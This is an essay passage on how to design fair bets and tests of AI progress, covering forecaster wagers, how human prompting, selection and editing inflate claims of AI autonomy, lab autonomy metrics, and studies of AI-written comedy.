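Even a bet with a numerical threshold and an official data source might need a judge. Vasco Grilo bet the forecaster David Manheim that US unemployment wouldn't average more than 8 percent in 2027. Grilo (2025), in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, named the Federal Reserve's published data as the source. People in the comments discussed what would happen if the government stopped collecting the figures for political reasons, and one suggestion was to pick an arbiter or call the bet off.

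### Yudkowsky and Christiano look for a bet

Better wording doesn't help if both sides expect the same result. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI, publicly tried to find something to bet on. Both thought AI could eventually transform the world, so neither was a skeptic in Marcus's sense, but they disagreed about how that would happen. Christiano expected progress mostly to follow trends, with very large increases in GDP before the most extreme changes. Yudkowsky thought that trends might continue or might break, and that startling results could come well before any large economic effect.

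Yudkowsky felt that events had already embarrassed people who thought like Christiano. Christiano replied that nobody could say who had been wrong unless both stated their predictions beforehand. But Christiano found his own predictions boring, and Yudkowsky allowed for surprises without predicting where they would occur.

A small example shows why this is so frustrating. Suppose Ann is 90 percent sure that AI will do most human work by 2050, and Bob thinks the chance is 10 percent. They look for a test due next year, and the best one they can find is a task to which Ann gives a 60 percent chance and Bob 50 percent. If an observer starts out trusting them equally and the AI system succeeds, her trust in Ann's view should rise from 50 percent to

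0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 55 percent

and if it fails, her trust should fall to about 44 percent. Ann and Bob are 80 points apart on 2050, yet the result hardly tells the observer which of them to believe. If Ann's probabilities are the right ones, it would take about 150 independent questions like this, on average, before the record favored her by 20 to 1.

Christiano did similar arithmetic during the exchange. He wanted Yudkowsky to name surprising events that Yudkowsky would give, say, a 20 percent chance each and Christiano would give 5 percent. If none of five such events happened, the record would favor Christiano by (0.95/0.80)^5, or about 2.4 to 1, which would be useful but far from decisive evidence.

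Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found one real disagreement, on whether an AI system could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 percent or more. Christiano first put it at less than 4 percent, then raised it to about 8 percent after looking through ten years of past problems and deciding he had been too confident. With forecasts this close, a gold medal would favor Yudkowsky by two to one, and a failure would favor Christiano by only about 1.1 to 1. AI systems did reach a gold-medal score in July 2025, but that is better evidence about who forecasts AI progress in mathematics well than about whether AI will transform the economy suddenly or gradually.

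Yudkowsky also complained about skeptics who keep saying that some achievement is more than five years away. They'll be right in most years, because the achievement arrives only once, and their record will look excellent until shortly before it fails. He recalled asking a group of prominent AI researchers for the least impressive thing that definitely couldn't be done within two years. They fell silent, until one named Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require working out what a pronoun refers to. By Yudkowsky's account, AI solved them the year after the two years were up, so the answer was only narrowly correct.

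### DeBoer's offer to Scott Alexander

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer published *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*. He was tired of predictions and wanted people to show him what AI was doing now. He offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would still be basically "normal" on February 14, 2029. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and had put his name to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress.

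DeBoer deliberately avoided using AGI as a test. In a passage quoted in the economist Arnold Kling's *AI and the Economy*, he explained that economic terms are "more-or-less objective and measurable", while AGI has no scientific definition and lets people change the standard. He reasoned that if AI is about to revolutionize everything, the effects should appear in large-scale economic data.

There were 17 conditions, and deBoer would win only if all of them held. The full list is in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a prediction market on the offer. These are some of the main ones:

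| Measure | Condition for deBoer to win |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | No higher than 18% |
| Labor force participation, ages 25–54 | At least 68% |
| Real GDP, compared with February 2026 | Between 30% lower and 35% higher |
| Labor productivity growth | No more than 8% in any year or 20% over three years |
| S&P 500 share index | Between 60% lower and 225% higher |
| Jobs in professional and business services | Down by no more than 35% |
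| Jobs in any single official occupational category | Down by less than 50% |
| Income share of the top 1% | Below 35% |

The limits are so wide that GDP could grow by about 10 percent a year for three years, which would astonish economists, and deBoer would still meet the GDP condition. One trader on Manifold objected that growth just inside the limits would count as a win for deBoer, even though it would be unprecedented and so support Alexander's view of AI.

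But deBoer loses the bet if a single condition fails. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that several conditions might hold or fail regardless of AI. The one on occupational categories is the most dangerous, because deBoer didn't say how broad a category had to be. Kling worried that some tiny group might shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. Traders argued about the same wording, and one suggested that interpreters and translators were already very vulnerable. If the condition covers categories that narrow, deBoer could lose even if the rest of the economy changed little.

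In a comment under Kling's post that is evidently his, deBoer explained why he had set such wide limits. Unemployment had reached 15 percent only about five years earlier, for reasons unrelated to AI, and he had found it difficult to set thresholds that an ordinary catastrophe wouldn't break. With stricter limits, he could more easily have lost without being wrong about AI.

He could have reduced the risk of a fluke by allowing himself one or two failures. Two bettors, Remmelt and Marcus, used a similar rule when they bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. They agreed that a crash would require at least two of three revenue figures, for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia's data-center business, to fall below set levels. Even so, they wrote in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* that it was hard to find criteria that other events couldn't confuse.

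In February 2026, traders gave deBoer a 60 percent chance of winning the bet. A companion market, Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal*, covered some of the conditions separately. Traders there gave the condition on occupational categories a 71 percent chance of holding, productivity 78 percent, GDP 86 percent, and two others 85 percent each. If these five were independent, the chance of all five holding would be only about 34 percent. The higher odds for the whole bet make sense if traders expected the conditions to fail together in a single upheaval, though some traders may not have compared the two markets.

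Alexander declined the three-year version. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes him as replying that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s, that the economic effects might take a few more years, and that he would make the same bet for 2036. DeBoer saw this as a retreat from an extravagant claim to one that was easier to defend, according to an interview summary in TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026).

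The charge looks unfair to Alexander. In June, *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026) defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2034. It separately gave a 25 percent chance that AI would actually be doing half of those jobs less than three years after AGI arrived. If the two estimates are independent, the chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and AI does half of those jobs less than three years later is about 6 percent, and that includes some cases where AI reaches the halfway mark after deBoer's date.

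A much smaller disruption could violate one of the 17 conditions, so Alexander's chance of winning would have been well above 6 percent. But a win for deBoer in 2029 would be weak evidence against a forecast centered on the 2030s. DeBoer's challenge was better suited to Suleyman, who had said that same month that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months.

The bet does little to separate optimists from skeptics. Kling, for example, gave deBoer about a 60 percent chance of winning, even though deBoer's skepticism didn't persuade him at all. He expected many or all of the limits to fail within six or eight years.

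### Probabilities and agreed updates

Because it is so hard to agree on one decisive bet, some forecasters publish a long list of questions with a probability for each. Ren and Khoja (2025) did this in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, partly to give people a clear basis for disagreeing with them. They gave an 85 percent chance that by the end of 2027 AI systems will be able to write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, which is almost exactly one of the Marcus–Brundage tasks. They gave a 75 percent chance that mid-budget-quality video games will be made without human intervention by the same date.

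A skeptic can write his own probabilities beside Ren and Khoja's without negotiating with them, then compare results later using a Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Suppose he gives AI systems a 40 percent chance of succeeding at the legal briefs, while Ren and Khoja give them 85 percent. If the systems succeed, Ren and Khoja score (0.85 − 1)² = 0.02 and he scores 0.36. If the systems fail, Ren and Khoja score 0.72 and he scores 0.16. Averaged over dozens of questions, the scores show who forecast better, even if no single question was decisive.

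Some of Ren and Khoja's questions also reduce the problem with judges. One is whether AI will be able to produce a number theory paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, by the end of 2029. They named the mathematician Daniel Litt as the judge, allowed $100,000 of computing per paper and ruled out detailed mathematical guidance. They can't know how Litt will rule, but a skeptic can find out what he thinks of AI mathematics before stating a probability. Another question is about spotting a particular rule violation in videos of chess games. Testers must first have had ample opportunity to search for videos that fool the system, which makes a lucky demonstration much weaker evidence.

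Whoever writes a list chooses its questions, so an optimist may leave out the tasks where a skeptic's predictions would have done best. An adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design the inquiry together, is meant to prevent this. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together skeptical superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and experts who were worried about AI. It looked for questions whose answers would change minds in both camps.

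One commenter on Astral Codex Ten was not surprised that the two groups disagreed as much after the discussion as before it. He argued that the most skeptical forecasters and the most worried experts are the people least likely to change their minds, and that good forecasters will already have looked for the best arguments. This is a reasonable objection to expecting much from the discussion, but a weaker objection to the search for questions, because someone who has heard every argument could still learn from future events.

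Both sides, then, need to state how much each result would change their estimates. Under probability theory, a person's present estimate must equal the average of their two revised estimates, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Suppose an optimist gives AGI by 2035 a 50 percent chance and thinks an AI system has an 80 percent chance of passing some test next year. If a pass would raise her estimate to 55 percent, a failure must lower it to 30 percent, since 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 30 = 50. She can't count a pass as slight evidence for her view and ignore a failure. The table adds a skeptic who gives the system a 40 percent chance of passing.

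| | Optimist's chance of AGI by 2035 | Skeptic's chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| If the system passes | 55% | 19% | 36 points |
| If it fails | 30% | 4% | 26 points |

Optimists and skeptics would still disagree after either result, but both would have changed their views by amounts they had promised in writing before they knew the result. Nobody can enforce such a promise. Christiano made a loose version of it in 2021, when he said he would shift toward Yudkowsky's view if Yudkowsky's predictions turned out to be as good as his own.

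## What it means for no human to help

An optimist and a skeptic can commit in writing to how much each test result will change their views and still disagree about whether the AI system passed by itself. A test that requires autonomy therefore has to specify which kinds of human help disqualify a system, and Marcus and Brundage's phrase "little or no human involvement" does not.

No test can exclude people entirely, because people wrote the text that a language model learned from, people built the model, and someone has to start it. A sensible condition for autonomy is that nobody supplied part of the ability that the test was meant to measure. If a machine writes a novel, a person can correct the page numbers without breaking this condition, but suggesting that the narrator should turn out to be the murderer might break it, because that may be the best idea in the book.

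### Where people can help

Splitting the work into stages makes it easier to see who did what. For each stage, the table lists one kind of help that barely affects what a success shows about the machine and one that affects it a lot.

| Stage | Help that matters little | Help that matters a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Asking for five minutes of stand-up on any subject | Picking an open question that an expert thinks is ready to fall |
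| Prompting | Stating the length and format | Supplying a premise, an outline or hints about the answer |
| Building the scaffold | Providing a web browser and a place to keep notes | Writing out a procedure for this one task |
| Producing attempts | Restarting the system after a power cut | Telling it halfway through to try another approach |
| Selecting | Taking whatever the system submits as final | Reading every draft and keeping the best |
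| Checking | Testing a result after the system has committed to it | Finding the mistake and sending the system back to fix it |
| Editing | Correcting typos | Cutting the weak half and rewriting the punchlines |
| Presenting | Printing the text | Giving it to a gifted comedian to perform |

Human help can undermine some conclusions about a system without undermining others. If a mathematician picks a hard problem and the system solves it, that is good evidence that the system can solve hard problems, but no evidence that it can find problems worth solving, which is often the harder part of research. Prompts can also reveal more of the answer than their writers realize. Someone who already suspects the answer can include so many hints that one of ten replies is bound to sound right.

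Scaffolds are hard to classify because every system needs one, and changing the scaffold can make a large difference, as it did to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. A general scaffold that works for thousands of tasks provides basic resources, while a scaffold for writing one kind of paper may contain most of the plan for the paper. A fair way to tell them apart is to fix the scaffold before its builders learn what the task will be.

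Steering a system while it works can look trivial in a transcript, even when it decides whether the project succeeds. Suppose a project has ten points at which the system must choose between two directions, it chooses correctly 70 percent of the time, and any uncorrected mistake makes the project fail. Alone, it finishes 0.7^10 of its projects, or about 3 percent. If a person says "no, the other way" after each mistake, it finishes all of them. The person speaks only about three times per project on average, so someone could truthfully report that the system did nearly all of the work.

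### Choosing the best of 300 jokes

Selection is even easier to overlook, because the person who selects adds nothing to the text. Suppose that 1 percent of a system's jokes are good and it writes 300 of them. The chance that at least one is good is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

So a person who reads all 300 jokes and can recognize a good one will find one about 95 percent of the time. Her audience hears only the joke she picks, so the result shows her taste as much as the machine's ability.

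A much better system that writes good jokes 20 percent of the time would be practically certain to produce a good one in 300 attempts. Hearing the chosen joke therefore favors the better system over the weaker one by only about 1.05 to 1, which is almost no evidence. If someone had instead picked one joke at random and it had been good, that would have favored the better system by 20 to 1.

Picking out the good jokes also takes little time. The weaker system would need about 1,000 attempts to produce ten good ones, and a person who spent ten seconds on each attempt could read them all in under three hours.

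In the extreme case, a program that prints random letters would eventually print a proof of an important theorem, and enough readers could find and publish it, but all the credit would belong to the readers. A language model is much better than such a program, so 300 attempts might be enough. The number of attempts someone had to read is therefore a rough guide to how much the machine contributed, and a report that omits this number is hard to interpret.

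Software can sometimes do the selecting. If a system writes 300 proofs and a proof checker rejects 299, no person has supplied any judgment, and the only concern is the cost. But a proof checker can't test whether a theorem is interesting, and nobody has an equally reliable checker for jokes.

### Generating good ideas and recognizing them

Some skeptics in online debates about AI accept that language models have produced a scientific insight at some point, but they ask for more. They want a system to both generate good ideas and recognize them, without people tailoring it to the task. It would have to do this at least as often as human scientists do, and in most fields rather than a few well-chosen ones.

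When good ideas are rare, a system needs very accurate judgment to pick them out. Suppose the system whose jokes are good 1 percent of the time approves 90 percent of its good jokes and 10 percent of its bad ones, which most people would call a decent sense of humor. Out of 300 jokes, it would approve about 2.7 good ones and 29.7 bad ones, so only about 8 percent of the jokes it approved would be good. For half of them to be good, it could approve no more than about 1 in 110 of the bad jokes.

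One of these skeptics described a demonstration that would change his mind. Somebody asks an AI system for a piece of software, and while writing it the system runs into an unsolved mathematical problem. It has to notice this instead of making up an answer, develop the missing theory, deal with any smaller problems, and deliver software about as good as a human programmer's. Nobody points out the problem or tells the system when its theory is wrong.

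He cared about this because research can't go much faster than a person if that person has to read each finding and decide what to investigate next. A system that does both itself doesn't have that limit.

One objection is that very few people could pass such a test without outside help. A critic compared it to asking whether a machine can write a symphony, when most people can't. Another participant replied that he could, because advanced composition classes require it, but he isn't typical. The objection correctly implies that a system that fails the test may still be intelligent, as with Turing's game. It is much weaker when the test is used to judge whether AI can replace researchers, because researchers as a group do find their own problems and reject their own bad ideas.

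People who wait for frequent, untailored success will change their minds late, because isolated successes with a lot of help will normally come first. It would be better to track both how often systems succeed and how much help they get.

Human authors have help too. Novelists have editors, scientists have colleagues and referees, and comedians try out jokes in small clubs and drop the ones that fail. It would be unfair to deny a machine credit for a novel because an editor suggested some cuts. But while readers know roughly what an editor does for a human novelist, they don't know what the editor did for the machine.

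A comparison could show how much an AI system contributed to a book that a human edited. Two equally good editors would each spend 400 hours on a draft, one by the AI system and the other by an unpublished novelist. If the finished books were equally good, the AI system would have done about as well as the novelist. A book by a third editor, who started without a draft, would show how much of the quality came from the editors. Because editors vary, one set of three books wouldn't prove much, but a dozen sets might.

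Partial automation is also worth measuring. Suppose making a new product takes 1,000 people, including 10 leading researchers, and AI replaces 90 percent of the other 990 but only one of the researchers. The work now needs 108 people. That would transform an industry, even though the system would fail any test that required it to replace all the researchers.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic grade autonomy

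AI companies have begun to grade how autonomous their own systems are at developing AI. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale them up. Very little of what the company's coding agents wrote was high-level planning. So the intern mostly works on the middle stages in the table, and people make most of the decisions at the beginning and end.

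The intern often needs help partway through a task as well. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This figure is hard to interpret. It covers only successes, so if agents succeeded at, say, 80 percent of such tasks, they completed fewer than 40 percent without intervention. But a researcher may interrupt an agent that would have succeeded alone. The figure also counts a one-word answer to a question the same as a complete change of plan.

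Anthropic's measure uses a scale from Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), which divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI had automated each one, from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Epoch AI calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At level 5, AI works "end to end with little or no human involvement". Epoch AI acknowledged that its ratings were quite subjective.

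Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or 4. None was at level 5, where a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

Level 5 is worded almost identically to the autonomy condition in the Marcus–Brundage bet. A novel or a discovery at level 4 would probably fail that condition, because a person would have corrected the system's course and approved the result. Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how many projects it finishes, since it could lead a quarter of the work on every project and complete none of them.

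At level 4, people still have to check what Claude produces, which limits how much it can speed up the work. At Anthropic, human review of code is already the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

How long a system works alone depends partly on the people using it. Anthropic found that in the longest sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code, the time the tool worked before stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic concluded that better models weren't the only cause and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them.

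OpenAI and Anthropic both evaluated their own AI's work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether its agents had succeeded. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic compiled its index from Slack messages and other internal records, and acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, described the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

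Companies may understate the pace of AI development as well as exaggerate it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that a risk report Anthropic published in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI.

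METR also found that human researchers remained in control and that AI had helped mainly as a research assistant, The Indian Express reported in November in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates are unreliable, but like the example of the 1,000 workers, they suggest that a system can be extremely useful long before it can work alone.

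METR's review is better evidence than a company's own announcement, but it depended on data Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees' access. These evaluators could check the autonomy ratings against the original records.

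### The George Carlin imitation

In comedy, a false claim of autonomy can be much cruder. In January 2024 the podcast *Dudesy* released an hour-long stand-up special called *George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead*. Carlin, one of the best-known American stand-up comedians, had died in 2008. The podcast's hosts, Will Sasso and Chad Kultgen, claimed that an AI, also called Dudesy, ran their show. At the start of the special, a voice introduced itself as this AI and said it had studied Carlin's work to imitate him.

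Carlin's estate sued later that month. A spokeswoman for Sasso then told the New York Times that Dudesy was a fictional character and that Kultgen had written the entire special. If that's true, anyone who had accepted the special as proof that AI could write an hour of stand-up was mistaken.

The spokeswoman's statement isn't conclusive, because the lawsuit had given the defendants a reason to credit a human. An AI author had been good publicity, but the estate was now alleging that they had copied Carlin's routines to train an AI, so a human author was easier to defend. The two sides settled that spring and the special was taken down. There was no trial to establish who or what had written it, though the drafts could have shown this quickly.

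### What a test should require people to disclose and log

Detailed logging is feasible. Anthropic says that about 30,000 agents work on its main internal platform at any one time, and that an automatic monitor examines every action before it takes effect. Recording how one system writes one comedy set is a far smaller job. The rules of a test should require a record of:

- Who chose the task, what else they considered, and whether anyone had already tried the system on it.
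- The exact version of the model and the whole scaffold, both fixed before anyone announces the task. A company that won't publish its scaffold could show it to the judges in confidence.
- Every prompt and every later message from a person, with the time, including those in runs that somebody abandoned.
- The number of attempts, the full output of each one, and the cost. If a team ran the system on fifty nights and filmed the best night, the judges need to know about the other forty-nine.
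- Who or what selected the final version. If the system did, its choice should be on record before any person reads the alternatives.
- Every check by a person or a program, and whether the system learned the result before it finished.
- The system's final version beside the published one, so that anyone can see the edits.
- Who performed or presented the work, and what they added to it.
- The hours that each person spent, and what they spent them on.

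Somebody with no stake in the result should keep the record. They should also watch the people involved, as Levy arranged for Kaissa's machine room in Moscow, because a software log won't include a suggestion made over lunch.

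## Original comedy as a test

Stand-up comedy is easy to test because a set lasts a few minutes, the judges need no special equipment, and the audience reacts immediately. The technology writer Daniel Miessler (2023) proposed a simple test in *What's My Bar for AGI?*. A person gives an AI system a topic, and the system writes a routine and delivers it as audio, like a track on a comedy radio station. The system passes if the listener laughs out loud.

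Miessler wanted routines like those of Dave Chappelle, Ricky Gervais and Louis CK, and thought that one success in ten attempts at a topic would be extraordinary. He was already using AI to write jokes in the style of famous comedians, but this took a lot of work on the prompts, so he required the system to do all the work once it had the topic. In the podcast episode *AI Comedians by 2026?* (Miessler, 2024), he compared a full AI-written set that makes people laugh to the Turing test in importance.

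He thought performing on a stage would be the true test, but he left out the stage robot because it would mix up comedy with robotics and with the uncanny valley, the unease that people feel at a machine that looks almost human. Marcus and Brundage dropped physical tasks from their bet for a similar reason. A robot's laughs on stage also aren't evidence that it can write comedy, because people may have written its jokes. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (Mirowski, Branch and Mathewson, 2025) describes a small robot that the roboticist Heather Knight had tell jokes written by people in 2010, while cameras tracked the audience and software used the reactions to choose the next joke.

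Miessler's terms would need tightening before anyone bet on them. A routine that gets one laugh in five minutes has gone badly, so the judges would need a minimum number of laughs. Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate of one in ten. A system with that success rate has a 35 percent chance of failing all ten, while one that succeeds one time in fifty has an 18 percent chance of at least one success. With fifty attempts and a pass mark of three, the better system would pass 89 percent of the time and the worse one 8 percent. It would also help to know how often a professional comedian succeeds when a stranger picks the topic and the comedian can't try out the material first.

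### Why comedy appeals to people who design tests

The setup of a typical joke leads the listener to expect one thing, and the punch line delivers another. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues call this incongruity a basic element of humor. The punch line has to be hard to predict but make sense as soon as the listener hears it. That seems hard for a language model, which learns by predicting likely text. In *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024), researchers found that models struggled to write jokes but beat crowd workers at removing them from satirical headlines by replacing the twist with something reasonable. The researchers suspected that models struggled to write jokes because they were trained to predict likely text.

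A comedian also has to know what the audience knows and how they feel about it. Michelle Robinson, who studies comedy at the University of North Carolina, said in Castanet's *Can AI ever be funny?* that chatbots seem good at the basic structure of jokes. But most good jokes are a little dangerous, and she thought chatbots couldn't match the provocation to the moment. Timing matters too. Improvisers who performed lines from an AI system on stage struggled with its delays and had the impression that audiences preferred a prompt reply to a better but late one.

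The biggest attraction of comedy as a test may be that the audience judges it immediately. A polite reader can call a dull poem interesting, but most people find it harder to fake laughter for five minutes. Mirowski and colleagues argue for testing AI comedy in theaters, where people have paid to have a good time, rather than on crowd workers who may not care. They belong to Improbotics, a company that puts AI on stage, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but it seems right that a bored survey taker is a poor substitute for an audience.

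### What "original" could mean

A joke is original only if the system didn't copy it. ChatGPT would usually have failed this test in early 2023. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked it for a joke a thousand times, using ten different wordings and starting a new conversation each time. More than 90 percent of the 1,008 jokes they received were the same 25, all of which were already in circulation. The most common, which came up 140 times, was about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field.

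About half of the remaining 99 were modifications of these familiar jokes. In one old joke, a man puts his money in the freezer because he wants cold hard cash, and in another he puts his watch in the blender to make time fly. ChatGPT also produced a version in which a man put his money in the blender to make time fly. That version might pass a plagiarism search, but it doesn't make sense and adds nothing else new.

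Gorenz and Schwarz (2024), in *How funny is ChatGPT?*, pointed out that such generic requests can be expected to produce repetitive jokes. They gave the same generation of ChatGPT a more specific task, writing satirical headlines, and found no sign online that it had copied any of them.

People can still use AI to disguise copying. In the fall of 2026, social media accounts showed AI-generated women performing stand-up, often with jokes taken word for word from real comedians. The New York comedian Natalie Cuomo counted seven to ten of her own jokes among them, according to a report in the Bengali-language newspaper Ajker Patrika. Another comedian found the AI version of her joke had reached more people than her own video. Anyone judging AI comedy by view counts would have credited AI with a joke she wrote.

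Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed a much stronger sense of originality in 2001, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. In their view, Turing's game encourages designers to trick the judges. They named their own test after Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything. Roughly, a system passes if it produces something and its designer can't explain how.

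This standard is hard to apply to language models. No engineer can trace in detail how a large model arrived at a particular punch line, so if the standard requires a detailed explanation, even the money in the blender passes. If a general explanation is enough, nothing passes, because an engineer can say of any output that the model learned patterns from text and then chose likely words. The result also depends on what the engineer knows, so a joke that was original this year would stop being original if researchers learned next year how to trace a model's steps. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) makes a simpler objection, that surprising results aren't the same as creative ones.

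Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech argued in New Scientist's *How Creative Is Your Computer?* (2014) that creativity should be the benchmark of humanlike intelligence. He developed a later version of the test, called Lovelace 2.0, in which a human judge sets conditions that the work must meet. This makes it much more useful for comedy. If the judge asks for five minutes about a bishop who has lost his library card, the system is very unlikely to have memorized a suitable routine.

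A workable definition of originality for a comedy test could therefore be fairly modest. The system gets the topic only when it starts to write, and a search finds neither the wording nor the main idea of its jokes in earlier material. This is at least as strict as the standard most human comedians have to meet.

### Single jokes

Gorenz and Schwarz ran two blind comparisons in the fall of 2023. In one, 105 American adults and ChatGPT 3.5 answered the same nine prompts, such as naming a lesser-known room in the White House or describing a friend's terrible singing. Another 200 people rated a random selection of the answers from 0 (not funny at all) to 6 (very funny). ChatGPT averaged 2.63 and the human writers 2.20. ChatGPT did better than 63 to 87 percent of the human writers, depending on the type of prompt, and did best on insults.

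Most adults aren't comedy writers, so Gorenz and Schwarz also compared ChatGPT with the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. They showed ChatGPT 50 of the newspaper's local-news headlines and asked for 20 more in the same style. Then 217 students each rated five headlines from ChatGPT and five from *The Onion*. *The Onion*'s headlines averaged 2.49 and ChatGPT's averaged 2.37, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. ChatGPT also wrote the highest-rated headline, about a local man who discovers a new emotion but still can't describe it.

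The professionals may well have been slightly funnier than ChatGPT, even though the difference wasn't statistically significant. About 49 percent of the students preferred *The Onion*'s headlines, 37 percent preferred ChatGPT's, and the rest had no preference. Among those with a preference, 57 percent chose *The Onion*, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7 percent of the time. On the other hand, all 20 of ChatGPT's headlines went into the experiment, while an editor had presumably already approved *The Onion*'s.

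All four averages are below the middle of the scale, so none of the writers made people laugh much. A headline of ten or fifteen words is also very different from the routine Miessler had in mind.

The result of such a comparison depends heavily on which people the machine has to beat. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) used *oogiri*, a Japanese game in which players give funny replies to a phrase or picture, to compare GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 with human replies that had received different numbers of votes. Raters gave the most popular human replies an average of 2.56 for funniness and the middling ones 1.91. A model that scored 2.2 would therefore beat the middling human replies but not the most popular ones.

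### Full sets

A comedian with a five-minute set has to establish a character, connect the jokes and hold the audience's attention between laughs. Professional comedians found the models of 2023 little help with this. Mirowski and colleagues recruited 20 who already used AI in their work, ten of them at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe, and had them write with ChatGPT or Google's Bard for about 45 minutes. One complaint was that the output resembled "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". In a questionnaire after the session, the comedians' average score on the Creativity Support Index was 54.6, where 90 is excellent and 50 is mediocre.

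These comedians were probably more sympathetic to AI than most of their colleagues. But the index measures how useful the software was to a writer, and no audience heard the results. Some of the blandness also came from safety rules. The comedians complained that the models refused to write about certain groups and so left out minority perspectives, including jokes that members of those groups might tell about themselves. Testing a commercial chatbot's comedy therefore partly tests its owner's policy on offensive language.

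*Not Human, Funnier* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Miessler's format. Each of its 32 participants listened to two AI sets, 7 to 12 minutes long, in a synthetic voice. For one set, the researchers only told the model to host a talk show and write a ten-minute transcript with jokes. For the other, they gave it detailed instructions, drawn partly from interviews with comedians, to joke about being a machine. Listeners rated the machine-themed set 4.89 for humor and the plain one 3.72. Nearly half criticized the plain set for only imitating a human, with old and common jokes. One listener stopped paying attention early on because the set kept repeating itself.

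The experiment shows that one AI set was funnier than another, but it didn't compare either with a human comedian's set. The winning set also benefited from instructions about comic technique, so its jokes about machines may not be the only reason it won. That set would fail Miessler's test anyway, because Huang and colleagues supplied the comic persona.

More examples of stand-up don't necessarily help a model either. *HumorGen* (2026) describes an attempt to improve a small joke-writing model by training it on 998 jokes by the comedian Shaun Eli. The model's rating in head-to-head comparisons fell from 1,084 to 653. If the ratings use the same scale as chess ratings, the retrained model would win only about 8 percent of its contests with the original. *HumorGen* attributes the drop to stand-up jokes, which it says depend on delivery and don't work as text. That is plausible, but some of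 the retrained model's jokes had no punch line, so the extra training may simply have damaged it.

### Live shows

Since 2018, Improbotics has staged improv shows in which some of the actors get their lines from an AI system through an earpiece. The software produces lines continuously, and a second performer picks the funniest or most relevant ones. At the 2024 Edinburgh festival, the actors read the lines in augmented-reality glasses and picked which ones to use themselves. In earlier shows by two of the company's members, the comedy came from a human actor's attempts to justify whatever a robot had said. The audience was laughing at a joint effort, so the machine's share would be difficult to work out.

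Improbotics has also tried a comedy version of the Turing test, in which some actors spoke lines from the AI system and others only pretended to. The audience's guesses should become less reliable as the models improve, but the actors also made them less reliable by learning to "sound like an AI". Audiences in a comedy test should therefore judge which set was funnier, not which came from a machine.

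In 2026 the British comedian Garrett Millerick competed against an AI double of himself. A company spent four months building it from the stand-up he had produced over a 15-year career (Millerick, 2026, *Could AI replace me?*). In his show at the Edinburgh Fringe, the audience sent in suggestions by phone and the double improvised. Reviewing the show for The List, Richardson (2026, *Garrett Millerick*) thought the double was better than many of the human performers at the festival, and funny, though not enough to win awards, but put Millerick ahead on points.

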